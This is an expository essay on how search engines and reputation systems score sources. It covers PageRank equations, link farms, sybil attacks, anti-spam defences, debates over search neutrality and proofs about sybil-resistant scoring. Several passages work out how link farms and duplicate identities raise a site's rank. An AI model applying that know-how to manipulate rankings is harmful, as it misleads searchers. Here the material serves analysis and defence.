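# Does defending trust procedures against manipulation bring back the designer's own judgement of which sources are reliable?

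## How sources are scored, how scores are gamed, and what neutrality could mean

Anyone who builds a search engine, a marketplace with seller ratings or an AI system that cites web pages has to decide how much the system should rely on each source. A source is anything that supplies claims and that a system can rank or cite, such as a website, publisher, account or person. The designer (the company, research team or community of editors that sets up and maintains the system) could in principle read and grade the sources, but doing this for the whole web would cost far too much and make the designer answerable for every grade. So designers usually rely on a trust procedure, a rule that turns signals about sources, such as links or customer ratings, into scores. People across the web have already linked to pages they found useful, so counting those links seems to spare the designer from having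 to form an opinion.

People who run sources learn what the procedure counts. A shop can write its own reviews, and a site owner can register a hundred domains and point them all at one page. Manipulation is anything a source's owner does to raise its score, or lower a rival's, without making the source more reliable. Designers respond with blacklists, penalties that staff impose by hand, lists of pre-approved sites and secret ranking rules. Each of these looks rather like the designer deciding whom to believe, which the procedure was supposed to avoid. Whether it is depends on how the scores work and on what "neutral" meant in the first place.

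### PageRank

PageRank, the link-counting method on which Google's founders built their search engine, is the standard example. Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues described it in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). They grant that a page's importance is "inherently subjective", since it depends on what the reader knows and cares about, but offer a way to rate pages "objectively and mechanically".

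The idea is that a page matters if pages that matter link to it. That is circular, but one can write the circle down as a set of equations and solve it. In the notation of Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, the score of a page p is

r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) · 1/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. ω(q) is the number of links leaving q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is a constant, by convention 0.85. For all pages at once the same equation reads

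r = αTr + (1 − α) · (1/N)

where r is the list of scores and T is a table of links, with 1/ω(q) in the cell for p and q if q links to p and 0 if it does not. To find the scores, one starts from a guess and applies the formula repeatedly. Gyöngyi and colleagues used 20 rounds for a web of 31 million sites.

A page's score has two parts. The first comes from the pages that link to it, each of which splits its own score equally among its outgoing links. The second, (1 − α)/N, is the same for every page, regardless of who runs it or what is on it. The score is roughly the share of time a reader would spend on the page if they clicked links at random but, with probability 0.15 at each step, jumped instead to a page picked at random from the entire web. As Gyöngyi and colleagues point out, PageRank uses no knowledge of a site's quality and does not explicitly penalise bad sites.

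### What a hundred pages can buy

Take α = 0.85. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N, the static part alone. Now suppose someone sets up 100 such pages and gives each of them a single link, all to the same target. The target's score is

(0.15/N)(1 + 0.85 · 100) = 12.9/N

which is 86 times the score of an unlinked page. Scores across the web add up to at most 1, so the average page has at most 1/N, and the target stands at about thirteen times the average. Nobody outside the scheme has linked to it.

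The spammer can do better than this. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works out which arrangement of a link farm (a group of pages under one spammer's control) gives the target the highest score. In the best arrangement, the boosting pages link only to the target, and the target links back to some or all of them. With k boosting pages and no links from outside, the target then scores (αk + 1)/((1 + α)N). For k = 100 and α = 0.85, that is about 46.5/N, or 310 times the score of an unlinked page. The gain comes from the links back, which return 0.85², or 72%, of the target's score to it through the boosting pages.

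Two spammers can also raise their scores by cooperating. If each has 100 boosting pages, and each target links to the other target instead of back to its own boosting pages, the formula in *Link Spam Alliances* gives both targets 86/N, nearly double what either could get alone. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina thought publishing all this did little harm because, in their experience, spammers already used all of these structures.

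Every page on the web starts with the same small score of 0.15/N, and a farm collects this score from many pages and sends it to one place. Treating pages equally therefore benefits farms as long as pages are cheap. Domains and hosting still cost some money, and building the pages takes the spammer some time. A farm also gains from links on outside pages. Some spammers post these links on unmoderated message boards. Others build what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a useful resource such as a copy of some Unix documentation, which attracts honest links and contains hidden links to the spam.

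The pattern of links doesn't always reveal a link farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that "web rings", in which sites link to one another in a circle, were among the earliest ways for people with a shared interest to organise their pages. A ring of spam targets can look the same. Gyöngyi and colleagues concede that it is generally hard to tell a cluster of sites with a real relationship from one built to boost its rank, although most people would agree on the blatant cases.

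The link farm is one form of a more general trick, in which one party forges multiple identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave the trick its name and described it in peer-to-peer networks, where a user might store copies of a file on several strangers' machines in case one of them is hostile. This precaution is worthless if the strangers are all the same person. A seller who rates himself from fifty accounts is using the same trick.

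Douceur shows that attackers can defeat a system in which established members vouch for new ones. If the system admits anyone for whom q existing members vouch, q colluding attackers can admit as many false members as they like. He concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as every participant having nearly the same computing resources. The authority only has to know who is distinct from whom, not who tells the truth, but somebody has to run it and everyone else has to trust them.

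### Four defences

Designers have four main ways of fighting back, and they act on the score at different points.

- A blacklist is a list of named sources that the designer excludes or marks down. Excluding a page takes it and its links out of T, so that it has no score and passes none on.
- A manual penalty leaves the formula alone and changes the outcome for one site after a person has looked at it. Google calls this a manual action, and sites that break its spam policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.
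- A seed set is a group of sources that the designer chooses in advance as trusted. It replaces the equal allowance 1/N with a list d that is zero for every page outside the group, so that r = αTr + (1 − α)d. The hundred-page farm then scores exactly nothing until a page with a positive score links to it. TrustRank, the method of Gyöngyi and colleagues, works this way.
- A hidden adjustment is a rule, weight or exception that the designer does not publish, for instance a discount on links from sites that share one internet address. It can enter the calculation anywhere.

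In that last case, the discount works partly because it is secret. A spammer who doesn't know about it has no reason to pay for separate addresses. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, argued in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), on his blog Laboratorium, that spammers would be delighted by a law requiring Google to use one uniform and fully public algorithm.

### Four senses of neutrality

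In June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, fell from the top three results to somewhere in the seventies, while staying near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft. Its founders went on to start the movement for "search neutrality", the idea that search engines should treat websites even-handedly. Grimmelmann, writing against this movement, examined the arguments for making neutrality a legal duty. He found eight different meanings of the term and thought none of them worked. The Technium, another blog, reproduces his list, which runs from not differentiating among websites at all to disclosing the algorithm and ranking only by general rules. The demand for no differentiation is unworkable, since people use search engines to sort websites. Some of the others work better as descriptions of a procedure than as law, and four senses are worth separating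 for trust procedures.

One sense is symmetry, which means that a procedure's scores depend only on the pattern of signals, so renaming the sources doesn't change them. If two sites swapped all their links, in and out, they would swap PageRank scores too. A seed set breaks this symmetry because the list d names particular sources. Symmetry is the most exact of the four senses because researchers have proved theorems about what symmetric procedures can and cannot withstand.

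Neutrality could also mean generality, where one published rule applies to everybody. Google claims this when it says that its spam policies cover all web results, including those from its own properties. But it also says on the same page that it may act against any type of spam it detects, whether or not the policies describe it, which weakens that claim considerably.

A third is abstention, meaning that nothing in the procedure comes from the designer's beliefs about accuracy. Hardly any procedure would strictly qualify, since anyone who counts links presumably believes that links go to decent pages more often than not. A more useful definition excludes only beliefs about particular sources. The designer may think that links are a good signal in general, but has no opinion about any particular newspaper or clinic, or at least keeps such opinions out of the procedure.

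The last is even burden. When sources fall into rival political, scientific or commercial camps, the procedure should not burden one camp more than another.

A procedure can be neutral in some of these senses and not in others. Suppose two camps in a dispute about diet each have 100 websites and are equally accurate. In the first camp, every site links to the other 99 and to nothing else. In the second, no site links to anything, and no outsider links to either camp. If N is the total number of sites being ranked, PageRank gives each site in the first camp 1/N and each site in the second 0.15/N, so the first camp's scores are nearly seven times higher. The formula is public, applies equally to everyone and ignores names, and its designer has no view about diet. Yet the burden falls almost entirely on the second camp, even though nobody has manipulated anything. The designer could equalize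 the scores by multiplying the second camp's by 6.67, but that would require a list of which sites belong to which camp, and the procedure would no longer treat the camps symmetrically.

Other combinations are also possible. A designer who chose a seed set at random would abstain from judging anyone's accuracy but would still break symmetry. The secret discount on shared addresses is symmetric but fails generality, because nobody outside the company can read the rule.

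One well-developed philosophical definition cuts across all four. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) ties neutrality to what a system is for. Search engines aim at relevance, so a search engine is neutral only if no other value affects how it ranks pages. Phillips-Brown argues that this is impossible, because relevance has several dimensions and nothing in the idea of relevance fixes their weights. Suppose a search for "hurricane" finds two pages. One explains at length how hurricanes form and discusses an obscure one, while the other deals briefly with Hurricane Katrina and with tornadoes. The first is more informative, but the second covers the more salient storm and a more similar kind of disaster. To rank one above the other, someone must decide how much each of these counts, and that decision has to depend on values other than relevance.

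Phillips-Brown accepts that the searcher's purpose sometimes fixes the weights, but answers the objection that it always does with the example of a child who is simply curious about hurricanes and has no purpose precise enough to fix them.

If the argument works for relevance, it probably works for reliability as well, since judging reliability also involves weighing many small errors against a single terrible one. The impossibility hardly affects symmetry, generality or abstention, because a designer could pick the weights by tossing a coin, publish them and apply them to every source alike. Abstention forbids a designer from hand-picking sites, but Phillips-Brown's definition allows it when the system aims to find accurate sources and the designer picks purely for accuracy, because this brings in no outside value. Abstention is the sense that matters most to whether the designer's own judgement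 has returned. The other three matter mainly because people so often take them as evidence of abstention.

### Two kinds of judgement

A designer who fights manipulation has to judge something. A reliability judgement is about whether what a source says tends to be true, as in "this clinic's advice is wrong". A conduct judgement is about whether a source has tampered with the signals, regardless of whether what it says is true, as in "this clinic bought its links".

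Definitions of spam differ in how much they rely on conduct. Google defines link spam by its purpose, as creating links primarily to manipulate rankings. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, an earlier paper by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, defines spamming as any action intended to boost a page's rank "without improving the true value of a page". This definition refers to value as well as purpose, and it isn't clear that a reviewer could apply it without first deciding what the page was worth.

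## Whether penalising manipulation is the same as judging reliability

Judging a source by its conduct can lead to the opposite verdict from judging it by its reliability. Suppose a health charity publishes accurate advice about diabetes and pays a hundred bloggers to link to it. Another site wrongly claims that a raw-food diet cures type 1 diabetes, and thousands of people link to it unprompted because they believe the claim. A reviewer who considered only conduct would penalise the charity and leave the diet site alone, while one who considered only reliability would do the opposite.

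The two reviewers would also need different evidence. One would need invoices showing that the charity bought links, the other would need medical evidence that the diet doesn't work, and neither would need the other's expertise. A designer who admires the charity still has a reason to penalise it. Paid links don't show what the bloggers think, and if the charity may buy them, so may people who sell fake cures, who probably have more money to spend.

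This suggests a test for any defence. If the penalty could change with the truth of a source's claims, even when what the source did to the signals stays the same, the defence contains a judgement about that source's reliability. A rule against buying links passes this test, at least on paper. It is harder to say whether designers can apply such a rule without being influenced by their opinion of the source.

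### The comparison with free-speech law

American courts draw a similar line when they review laws that restrict speech. A content-based law, such as a ban on leaflets criticising the mayor, restricts speech because of its topic or message. The government must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. A content-neutral law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its message, and courts are much more lenient with it. A limit on loudspeakers at night is content-neutral, and an officer can enforce it by measuring the volume without judging what is said.

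A rule isn't necessarily content-based just because someone has to read the material to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court treated a billboard rule as neutral on its face even though inspectors had to read each sign to learn whether it advertised something on the same premises. A reviewer can likewise read a page to see whether its links make sense there without judging whether the page is true. But courts treat even a neutrally worded law as content-based if the government adopted it because it disliked a message. The same should apply to a link rule that a designer wrote to suppress one side's pages.

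The comparison with a city fails because the First Amendment restrains governments, and search engines are mostly private. *The Google Dilemma* (Grimmelmann, 2008) recounts a case in which a federal court held that Google's rankings were protected speech. Under that ruling, the First Amendment protects Google's freedom not to be neutral.

A city can turn down loudspeakers without deciding which speaker is best, but a search engine has to prefer some pages to others because of their content. Grimmelmann argues in *Speech Engines* that search engines are best understood as advisors who help users sort through information, not as passive conduits or editors. On this view, a search engine that ignored content would be useless as an advisor.

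The last difference matters most here. A noise limit protects people's sleep, which has nothing to do with the merit of the speech. A rule against buying links protects a signal that the designer uses because links tend to go to better pages. The purpose of the link rule therefore involves quality, even if nobody has to assess quality to apply it. The next three arguments are each meant to show that applying the rule involves quality too.

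### Whether manipulation means getting more than one deserves

1. To manipulate a procedure is to raise a source's score above what the source deserves.
2. What a source deserves depends on how reliable it is.
3. So nobody can find that a source has manipulated its score without judging how reliable it is.

A score can be too high without anyone having manipulated it. The diet site ranks far above what its accuracy would justify, yet its owner has done nothing to the links. Manipulation can also favour the better candidate, and an election official can throw out a bribed vote without any view on who would make the better mayor. Manipulation can be defined by where the signal came from. A paid link counts, for example, because it exists only because somebody paid for it, and not because the blogger wanted readers to see the page.

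The definitions given earlier, including the one in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, mention quality, which a defender of the argument could cite. But a reviewer applying them only has to judge whether a page has improved, not how good it is. Paying bloggers changes nothing on the charity's pages, so a reviewer can know that its advice is as accurate as before without knowing how accurate it is.

Penalising manipulation is harder to separate from judging reliability when the owner changes the site itself. Suppose the charity hears that the ranking favours longer pages with references, and rewrites its advice accordingly. The pages are now more reliable if the references are good, but not if they are padding, and the reviewer can't tell which without assessing the content. So the argument from desert has some force for changes to the text, though it fails for bought links.

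Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how platforms shape public debate, raises the different objection that conduct itself has no natural dividing line between genuine signals and gaming. In *Algorithmically recognizable* (2017), he describes a continuum that runs from link spam and paid links, through asking readers to link and sharing a page in the hope that it spreads, to links from strangers who stumbled on it. Most sites use some mixture of these. He calls the distinction "arbitrary but conventional".

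His main example is a campaign against the US senator Rick Santorum. In 2003 the columnist Dan Savage, angry at Santorum's remarks about homosexuality, had his readers choose an obscene new meaning for the senator's surname and put the winner on a website. Readers, bloggers and reporters linked to it, and for most of a decade it was Google's top result for "Santorum". Savage organised the campaign, but many of the people who linked to the site did so sincerely. A rule against coordinated linking would penalise them, along with a good deal of ordinary political organising, while a rule against paid linking would not.

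Gillespie is right that someone at Google has to choose between such rules, and that the choice has political consequences. But the choice is about which ways of gathering links to allow, and Google can make it without deciding whether any particular page is true.

The line between acceptable optimisation and manipulation also moves. The sociologist Malte Ziewitz did fieldwork among British search-optimisation consultants, who try to get their clients' sites ranked higher. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises the study as being about the consultants' "ethical work". They have to present what they do as good optimisation, while the search engines leave them to work out much of the boundary between good and bad. *Shady Cultures*, an essay on the same trade, compares the consultants to lobbyists and doping doctors. According to the essay, search engines generally tolerate the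 work but will penalise or drop a site if they think it has gone too far.

Because this boundary shifts, a reviewer can decide that a site he dislikes has gone too far, and even "Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" describes spam as subjective. But a rule can be unsettled and still be about conduct. Sports authorities keep revising the list of banned drugs, but doping tests still don't measure how fast an athlete can run.

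### Whether weighing the evidence brings values in

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas has since extended this argument, known as the argument from inductive risk, to earlier steps in research, such as classifying borderline tissue samples in studies of whether dioxin causes cancer. The argument can also be applied to manipulation.

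1. A reviewer can't observe why a link exists and has to infer it from evidence.
2. The evidence usually leaves some chance that the site is innocent, so the designer has to decide how much of a chance to accept.
3. That depends on how bad a wrongful penalty is compared with missed manipulation.
4. How bad each of these is is a value judgement.
5. So nobody can penalise manipulation without making a value judgement.

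One can write the threshold down. Let p be the probability that the site manipulated its score, W the cost of penalising an innocent site and M the cost of missing a guilty one. Penalising has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM, so the designer should penalise when

p > W/(W + M)

If a wrongful penalty is nine times as bad as a miss, the designer should be at least 90% sure that a source is manipulating before penalising it. If the two are equally bad, 50% is enough. The idea of manipulation doesn't determine how bad one error is relative to the other. Similarly, Phillips-Brown argues that the aim of sorting foster children by their risk of abuse if they return home doesn't determine whether an algorithm's "high risk" category should begin at 10%, 20% or 50%.

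The conclusion seems true, but it doesn't make penalising manipulation the same as judging reliability. A designer can decide that wrongful penalties are nine times as bad as misses, and apply that ratio to every source, without judging whether any particular source is reliable.

But the designer will often have good reasons to set W differently for different sites. Demoting a diabetes site hurts patients if the site is accurate, but may well help them if it is false. Suppose she therefore sets W at nine times M for sites she believes and equal to M for sites she doesn't. A site with a 70% chance of having bought its links will then keep its rank if she believes it and lose it if she doesn't.

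A reviewer can also treat a site's reliability as evidence of whether it bought links. Suppose a certain pattern of links is four times as likely at a site that bought links as at one that didn't. If 10% of health sites buy links, the pattern raises the probability that a health site bought them to about 31%. If half of the sites that sell miracle cures buy links, the same pattern raises the probability for one of those sites to 80%. With a threshold of 50%, the reviewer would penalise the cure-seller but not the charity, even though the link evidence is identical, because of what the cure-seller says.

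The designer could refuse both moves by using one cost ratio and ignoring content. She would then make more mistakes than necessary, and those mistakes would do more harm. Douglas holds that scientists are as responsible as anyone else for the foreseeable consequences of their errors. If the same is true of designers, this one would seem to be responsible for the extra harm. So the argument from inductive risk shows why a conscientious designer would be tempted to add reliability judgements to penalties for manipulation, but it doesn't prove that the penalties must contain them.

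The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A search engine could similarly count each link in proportion to the probability that it is sincere, so that a link with a 70% chance of being paid for counts as 0.3 of a link. This removes the threshold, but someone still has to estimate the probability, and the page's content remains useful evidence for that estimate.

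Checking sites at random doesn't remove the choice either. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. A Republican has a two in three chance of being interviewed if the newspaper picks a candidate at random, but a one in two chance if it first picks a party at random. Likewise, a search engine that investigates randomly chosen sites will spend more of its time on whichever camp has more sites, and random selection doesn't by itself make that the neutral option.

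### Whether the test itself needs a trusted judge

1. A designer should act on a test for manipulation only if there is reason to trust the test.
2. That reason has to come from another test, or from cases where the designer already knows the answer.
3. Another test would need a further test behind it, and so on without end.
4. So the designer has to start from cases that somebody judged without a test.
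5. Those starting judgements are judgements about which sources to trust.

This is a version of what Roderick Chisholm called the problem of the criterion. We need a criterion to pick out which of our beliefs are knowledge, but we need examples of knowledge to check whether the criterion is any good. Chisholm thought we could start from the examples, start from a criterion or become sceptics. He preferred to start from the examples, and admitted that this begs the question.

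William Alston found a related circle in arguments that sense perception is reliable. Someone might list the many times they seemed to see a cup and there was a cup, but they would have used their eyes to check. Alston called this epistemic circularity. He thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable, but someone who trusts a crystal ball can produce an argument of the same form.

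The regress argument is weak, for trust procedures, where it moves from needing some starting judgements to needing judgements about sources. To check a test for bought links, a designer needs some sites that she knows bought links. She can identify them from invoices and confessions, or buy links herself and see whether the test catches them. She has to trust her own records and observations, but she doesn't need a view about diabetes. The same regress would arise for someone checking a thermometer, so it can't show that spam is a special case.

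The argument is stronger when a designer judges the test by whether it improves the search results, instead of whether it catches bought links. Eric Goldman, a law professor, notes in InformIT's *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* that search engines manually inspect their results and adjust the ranking accordingly. Suppose that two rules catch bought links equally often, and the engineers keep the one that does less damage to sites they consider good. Their opinions about which sites are good have then shaped the rule, even though reviewers will cite conduct for every later penalty and may never think about accuracy. To detect this, the check proposed earlier has to cover the choice of rule as well as single penalties.

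### The dispute over search neutrality

Legal scholars and others have debated a related question since about 2000, mostly in terms of fairness to websites. Introna and Nissenbaum's *Shaping the web* (2000, reprinted 2007) claimed that search engines systematically favoured some types of site over others, sometimes by design, sometimes by accident, and that this was a political problem as well as a technical one.

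Goldman replied that bias in search engines is necessary and even desirable. He argued that search engines are media companies, and that choosing a ranking's factors and their weights expresses an editorial judgement about what makes content valuable. If he is right, there was never a neutral ranking for spammers to corrupt or for penalties to restore. But a designer can choose factors and weights and still abstain, because abstention excludes only beliefs about particular sources.

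Frank Pasquale and Oren Bracha argued in *Federal Search Commission?* (2007) for some regulation of how search engines manipulate and structure their results, and held that the First Amendment, properly understood, allows it. Goldman complained in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines* that they had concentrated on cases where a search engine deliberately and manually suppresses a particular site for an illegitimate reason.

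Grimmelmann goes further and doubts that the demand for neutral ranking is coherent. To say that a search engine ranked a site wrongly, one needs an idea of the right ranking. *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"* (Goldman, 2011) quotes his response to the complaint that Yahoo still ranked Foundem highly after Google had stopped. He says that this was only Yahoo's opinion, and that Yahoo could have been the one that was mistaken.

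Grimmelmann rejects eight principles, including one that search engines should rank sites only by general rules, without promoting or demoting any site individually. Of the eight, this comes closest to banning the designer's own judgement of sources. He answers that search optimisation is "an endless game of loopholing", and that a ban on individual intervention would stop engines from closing loopholes quickly and punishing the people who use them. Cutts, in *An interesting essay on search neutrality*, quotes this approvingly as the reason that Google, his employer, takes manual action against spam. It is a good argument for judging individual sites, but only on their conduct, because the people engines would punish are those who exploit loopholes.

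This scepticism is less of a problem for narrower demands. Phillips-Brown thinks full neutrality is impossible but allows for "local" neutrality, which requires only that values of a certain kind stay out of the ranking. For example, a search engine could keep its operator's politics out. By the same reasoning, abstention is possible too.

Local neutrality can still burden some parties more than others. If the engine gives a lot of weight to how well known a topic is, a struggling minor party will rank low. Phillips-Brown thinks that party has some grounds for complaint, because the operator could just as well have chosen other weights. A party whose pages are less relevant under any weighting doesn't have those grounds.

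In January 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission closed a long investigation of Google and declined to create a search-neutrality principle in antitrust law. Crane, in *After Search Neutrality*, proposed a narrower rule that distinguishes an engine promoting its own properties from one demoting its rivals'. Like the conduct rule, this rule gives courts something to look for without requiring them to know the correct ranking.

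### The two sites again

Two episodes in Grimmelmann's history of Google resemble the charity and the diet site. In 2002 Search King, an Oklahoma company, sued Google after its score on the ten-point PageRank scale fell overnight from 8 to 4. Observers said that Search King ran a link farm, where unrelated clients such as florists and car dealers paid to link to one another. Google didn't admit to changing the score by hand, but argued that it would have had good reason to. In 2004 the top result for the search "jew" was Jew Watch, an antisemitic site. Activists petitioned Google to remove it, but Google refused and posted a notice saying that it too found the results disturbing, and that its employees' beliefs did not affect the results.

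Grimmelmann takes these cases to show a tension between Google's pride in automation and its willingness to intervene. Distinguishing conduct from reliability removes much of that tension, because Search King was accused of tampering with links, while Jew Watch was criticised for what it said. Some tension remains, because Google let two campaigns run that a strict rule against organised linking would have caught. Activists asked people to link the word "Jew" to a Wikipedia article instead, and neo-Nazi sites organised links back to Jew Watch.

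The designer can penalise the charity in two ways. She can discard the bought links, which returns the charity to the score it would have had without them, and she can also lower its score further as a punishment. Discarding the links is often not enough to deter buyers. Suppose that buying links costs 10, that success is worth 100, and that the designer catches half of all buyers. If she only discards the links, a buyer expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. To reduce the expected gain to zero, the punishment must make a caught buyer lose a further 80. None of these numbers depends on whether the buyer's medical advice is right. The nearest real case may be J.C. Penney, an American retailer that, as Gillespie reports, Google temporarily demoted for optimising its site in ways Google deemed unacceptable. Google objected to the optimising, not to anything false on the site.

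Penalising the charity means that people with diabetes see worse advice. This is the strongest objection to a pure conduct rule, and it is serious if the procedure is meant to give people accurate answers. A designer who exempts the charity for that reason has made a reliability judgement. She could instead penalise the charity like anyone else and have a separate, openly stated rule that favours accurate medical sites. She would still be judging reliability, but people could see where she does so.

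The diet site poses the opposite problem, because a conduct rule gives the designer no grounds to act against it. She may be tempted to stretch the rule. Suppose the diet's supporters ask one another online to link to the site, and supporters of a cancer charity do the same for theirs. If the designer penalises only the diet campaign for "coordinated manipulation", her actual reason is that she disbelieves the site. An outsider could discover this by comparing how she treated the two campaigns, provided that she published her penalties.

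### Possible answers

One possible answer is that every defence against manipulation includes a judgement of reliability. For that to be true, every defence would need a step that depends on whether a source's claims are true, or on whether somebody thinks they are. Designers plainly make value judgements, but that isn't enough to meet this condition. Engineers who choose between rules by looking at the results come close to meeting it, but they could choose by looking only at how well each rule catches links they know somebody paid for.

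A rule against paid links, with a single threshold for everybody, doesn't seem to need the designer's judgement of which sources are reliable. Judging whether a rewritten page has improved is much more likely to need it. A seed set that someone picked for accuracy does embed that judgement, although seed sets can be picked in other ways.

Whether penalising manipulation amounts to judging reliability probably depends on the defence and is a matter of degree. Wikipedia's editors, for example, keep one list for sites that people have spammed and another for sites they consider unreliable. In principle, one could measure the degree for any defence by the share of its penalties that would change if the truth of the sources' claims changed but their conduct did not. The share would be zero for a rule that staff applied mechanically to invoices, and close to one for a list of sites that publish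 invented news. Most real defences probably fall in between, depending on what designers do as well as how they word their rules.

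## What has been proved about procedures that treat all sources alike

Designers would not need to penalise anyone if sources gained nothing by forging signals. Since about 2000, computer scientists have looked for scoring procedures that remove the gain from forgery, mostly for file-sharing networks and online markets, and have proved several theorems about which ones are possible. Each theorem covers every procedure that meets its assumptions, including procedures nobody has thought of yet, so there is little to dispute except the assumptions.

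### Telling identities apart

Douceur's case for a central authority concerns a step before any scoring, when the system has to find out whether two accounts belong to different parties. Douceur argues that two strangers can only prove this directly by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For instance, a computer might send every account its own puzzle that takes a minute of computing, and accept only the accounts that answer within the minute.

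Even if everyone takes the test at the same moment, an attacker whose machine is 50 times as fast as the slowest machine the system wants to admit can answer for 50 accounts. If accounts can take the test on different days, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass as many times as he likes, each time under a different name.

Vouching has a similar weakness, even when no member is dishonest. Suppose 1,000 honest members each test newcomers on their own schedule, and the system admits anyone for whom 10 of them vouch. An attacker with one ordinary computer can divide the members into 100 groups of 10, pass the test as a different newcomer with each group, and end up with 100 accounts.

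Equal computing resources are therefore not enough. A system without an authority would also need everyone to test everyone at the same time, and a vouching threshold higher than the number of bad participants. Douceur thought a large system could neither assume these conditions nor bring them about. His model includes other assumptions that help the defender (for example, messages between honest parties always arrive), so the result would still hold if the model were more realistic.

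Some systems that appear to have no authority depend on one indirectly. Douceur mentions a storage network that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relies on ICANN, which coordinates how those addresses are assigned. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have weakened the network's protection, although the feature's designers weren't thinking about storage. A search engine that discounts links between sites at the same address depends on ICANN in the same way. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers either recommended certification by an authority or stated the problem without solving it. It adds that such an authority must make sure each party gets exactly one identity, which is the hard part.

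### The copying theorem

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric scoring rule can make false identities useless. Their result uses four definitions.

- A trust graph G is a set of sources together with a number t(i, j) for each pair, which records how far source i trusts source j. For web pages, t(i, j) can be 1 if i links to j and 0 if not.
- A reputation function F takes the whole graph and returns a score F(v, G) for every source v. PageRank is one such function. F is symmetric if renaming the sources only renames the scores.
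- In a sybil strategy, a source v replaces itself with a group of identities, which gives a new graph G′. It may divide its existing links among the group and draw any links it likes inside the group, but it can't make outsiders link to it. Merging the group back into one source would give G again.
- F is value-sybilproof if no identity in the group ever scores higher in G′ than v scored in G. F is rank-sybilproof if v can't catch up with anyone this way, so that a source w that scored above v in G still scores above every identity in the group in G′.

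A short proof shows that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, except for useless ones that give every source in a graph the same score.

1. Take any graph in which some source w has the top score and another source, v, scores less.
2. Let v make a copy of every source, itself included, and link the copies to one another exactly as the originals link to one another. It draws no links between the copies and the originals.
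3. The attacker's group consists of v and all the copies. Merging the group gives back the original graph, so this is a permitted sybil strategy.
4. The new graph has two identical halves. If every source swaps names with its copy, the graph stays exactly the same.
5. A symmetric function must therefore give w and the copy of w the same score.
6. The copy of w belongs to v. So v now has an identity level with w, which used to rank above it.

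Take three sites, where A and B each link to C, and C links to B. Nobody links to A, so it comes last. The owner of A now registers three more domains, A′, B′ and C′, and copies the links. PageRank with α = 0.85 gives these scores:

| Site | Before | After copying | After A also links to C′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.464 | 0.232 | 0.199 |
| C | 0.486 | 0.243 | 0.205 |
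| A′ | – | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| B′ | – | 0.232 | 0.264 |
| C′ | – | 0.243 | 0.282 |

Copying alone produces a tie for first place. Adding one link from A to C′ breaks the tie in the attacker's favour, and A's owner then holds the top two places.

The example also shows why the theorem is about rank rather than value. If B's owner had done the copying, his best identity would have tied with C, even though its score would have been only 0.243, little more than half of B's original 0.464. PageRank scores add up to 1, so adding sites dilutes everyone's score. A symmetric function could be value-sybilproof if its scores shrank fast enough as the number of sources grew, but that would not help a search engine much, since its users see only the ranking.

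Two related results rule out some obvious repairs. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides based on the textbook chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011), reports that the theorem still holds if the attacker may add only one identity, since there will be some graph in which one is enough. The slides also report that, under any symmetric function in which an extra incoming link never lowers a source's rank, some source can improve its rank without false identities by misreporting whom it trusts. For example, if B moved its link from C to A, the three sites would form a ring and score a third each, bringing B level with C.

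The theorem does not establish how much an attacker must spend to achieve a given gain. If a domain costs $10, copying three sites would cost $30, but copying the 31 million sites in the TrustRank study would cost $310 million. An attacker will often find a cheaper method, such as the hundred-page link farm.

### Procedures that start from a chosen source

Some asymmetric procedures resist false identities. The best-known ones start from one chosen source and measure how much trust reaches the others from it.

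One of these functions uses maximum flow. It treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and a source's score is the most water that could flow to it from the starting source s. The function is value-sybilproof because any water that reaches the attacker's identities must enter through pipes that outsiders built, and adding pipes between those identities doesn't bring in any more.

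Maximum flow isn't rank-sybilproof, though. Suppose s trusts v with capacity 2 and w with capacity 1, and v trusts w with capacity 2. Then v scores 2 and w scores 3, since w receives 1 unit directly and 2 through v. Now v splits into two unconnected identities, one keeping the link from s and the other keeping the link to w. The first identity still scores 2, but w drops to 1, so the attacker has overtaken w without raising its own score. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as rank-sybilproof as well, but this can't be right if attackers may divide their existing links among their identities. Loiseau's slides agree with the example.

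PathRank scores sources by the length of the shortest path to them from s, counting a more trusting link as shorter. It is sybilproof in both senses. Any path from s to one of the attacker's identities must first enter the group through an outsider's link, so no false identity can be closer to s than the attacker already was. The attacker can cut paths that run through it, but this only hurts sources that depend on those paths, which are further from s than the attacker and so already rank below it.

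PathRank gets this protection by using only the best path, so a clinic recommended by a thousand trusted sites ranks no higher than a clinic recommended by one, if the paths are equally short. A designer who wants to use the other 999 recommendations has to give up some of the protection.

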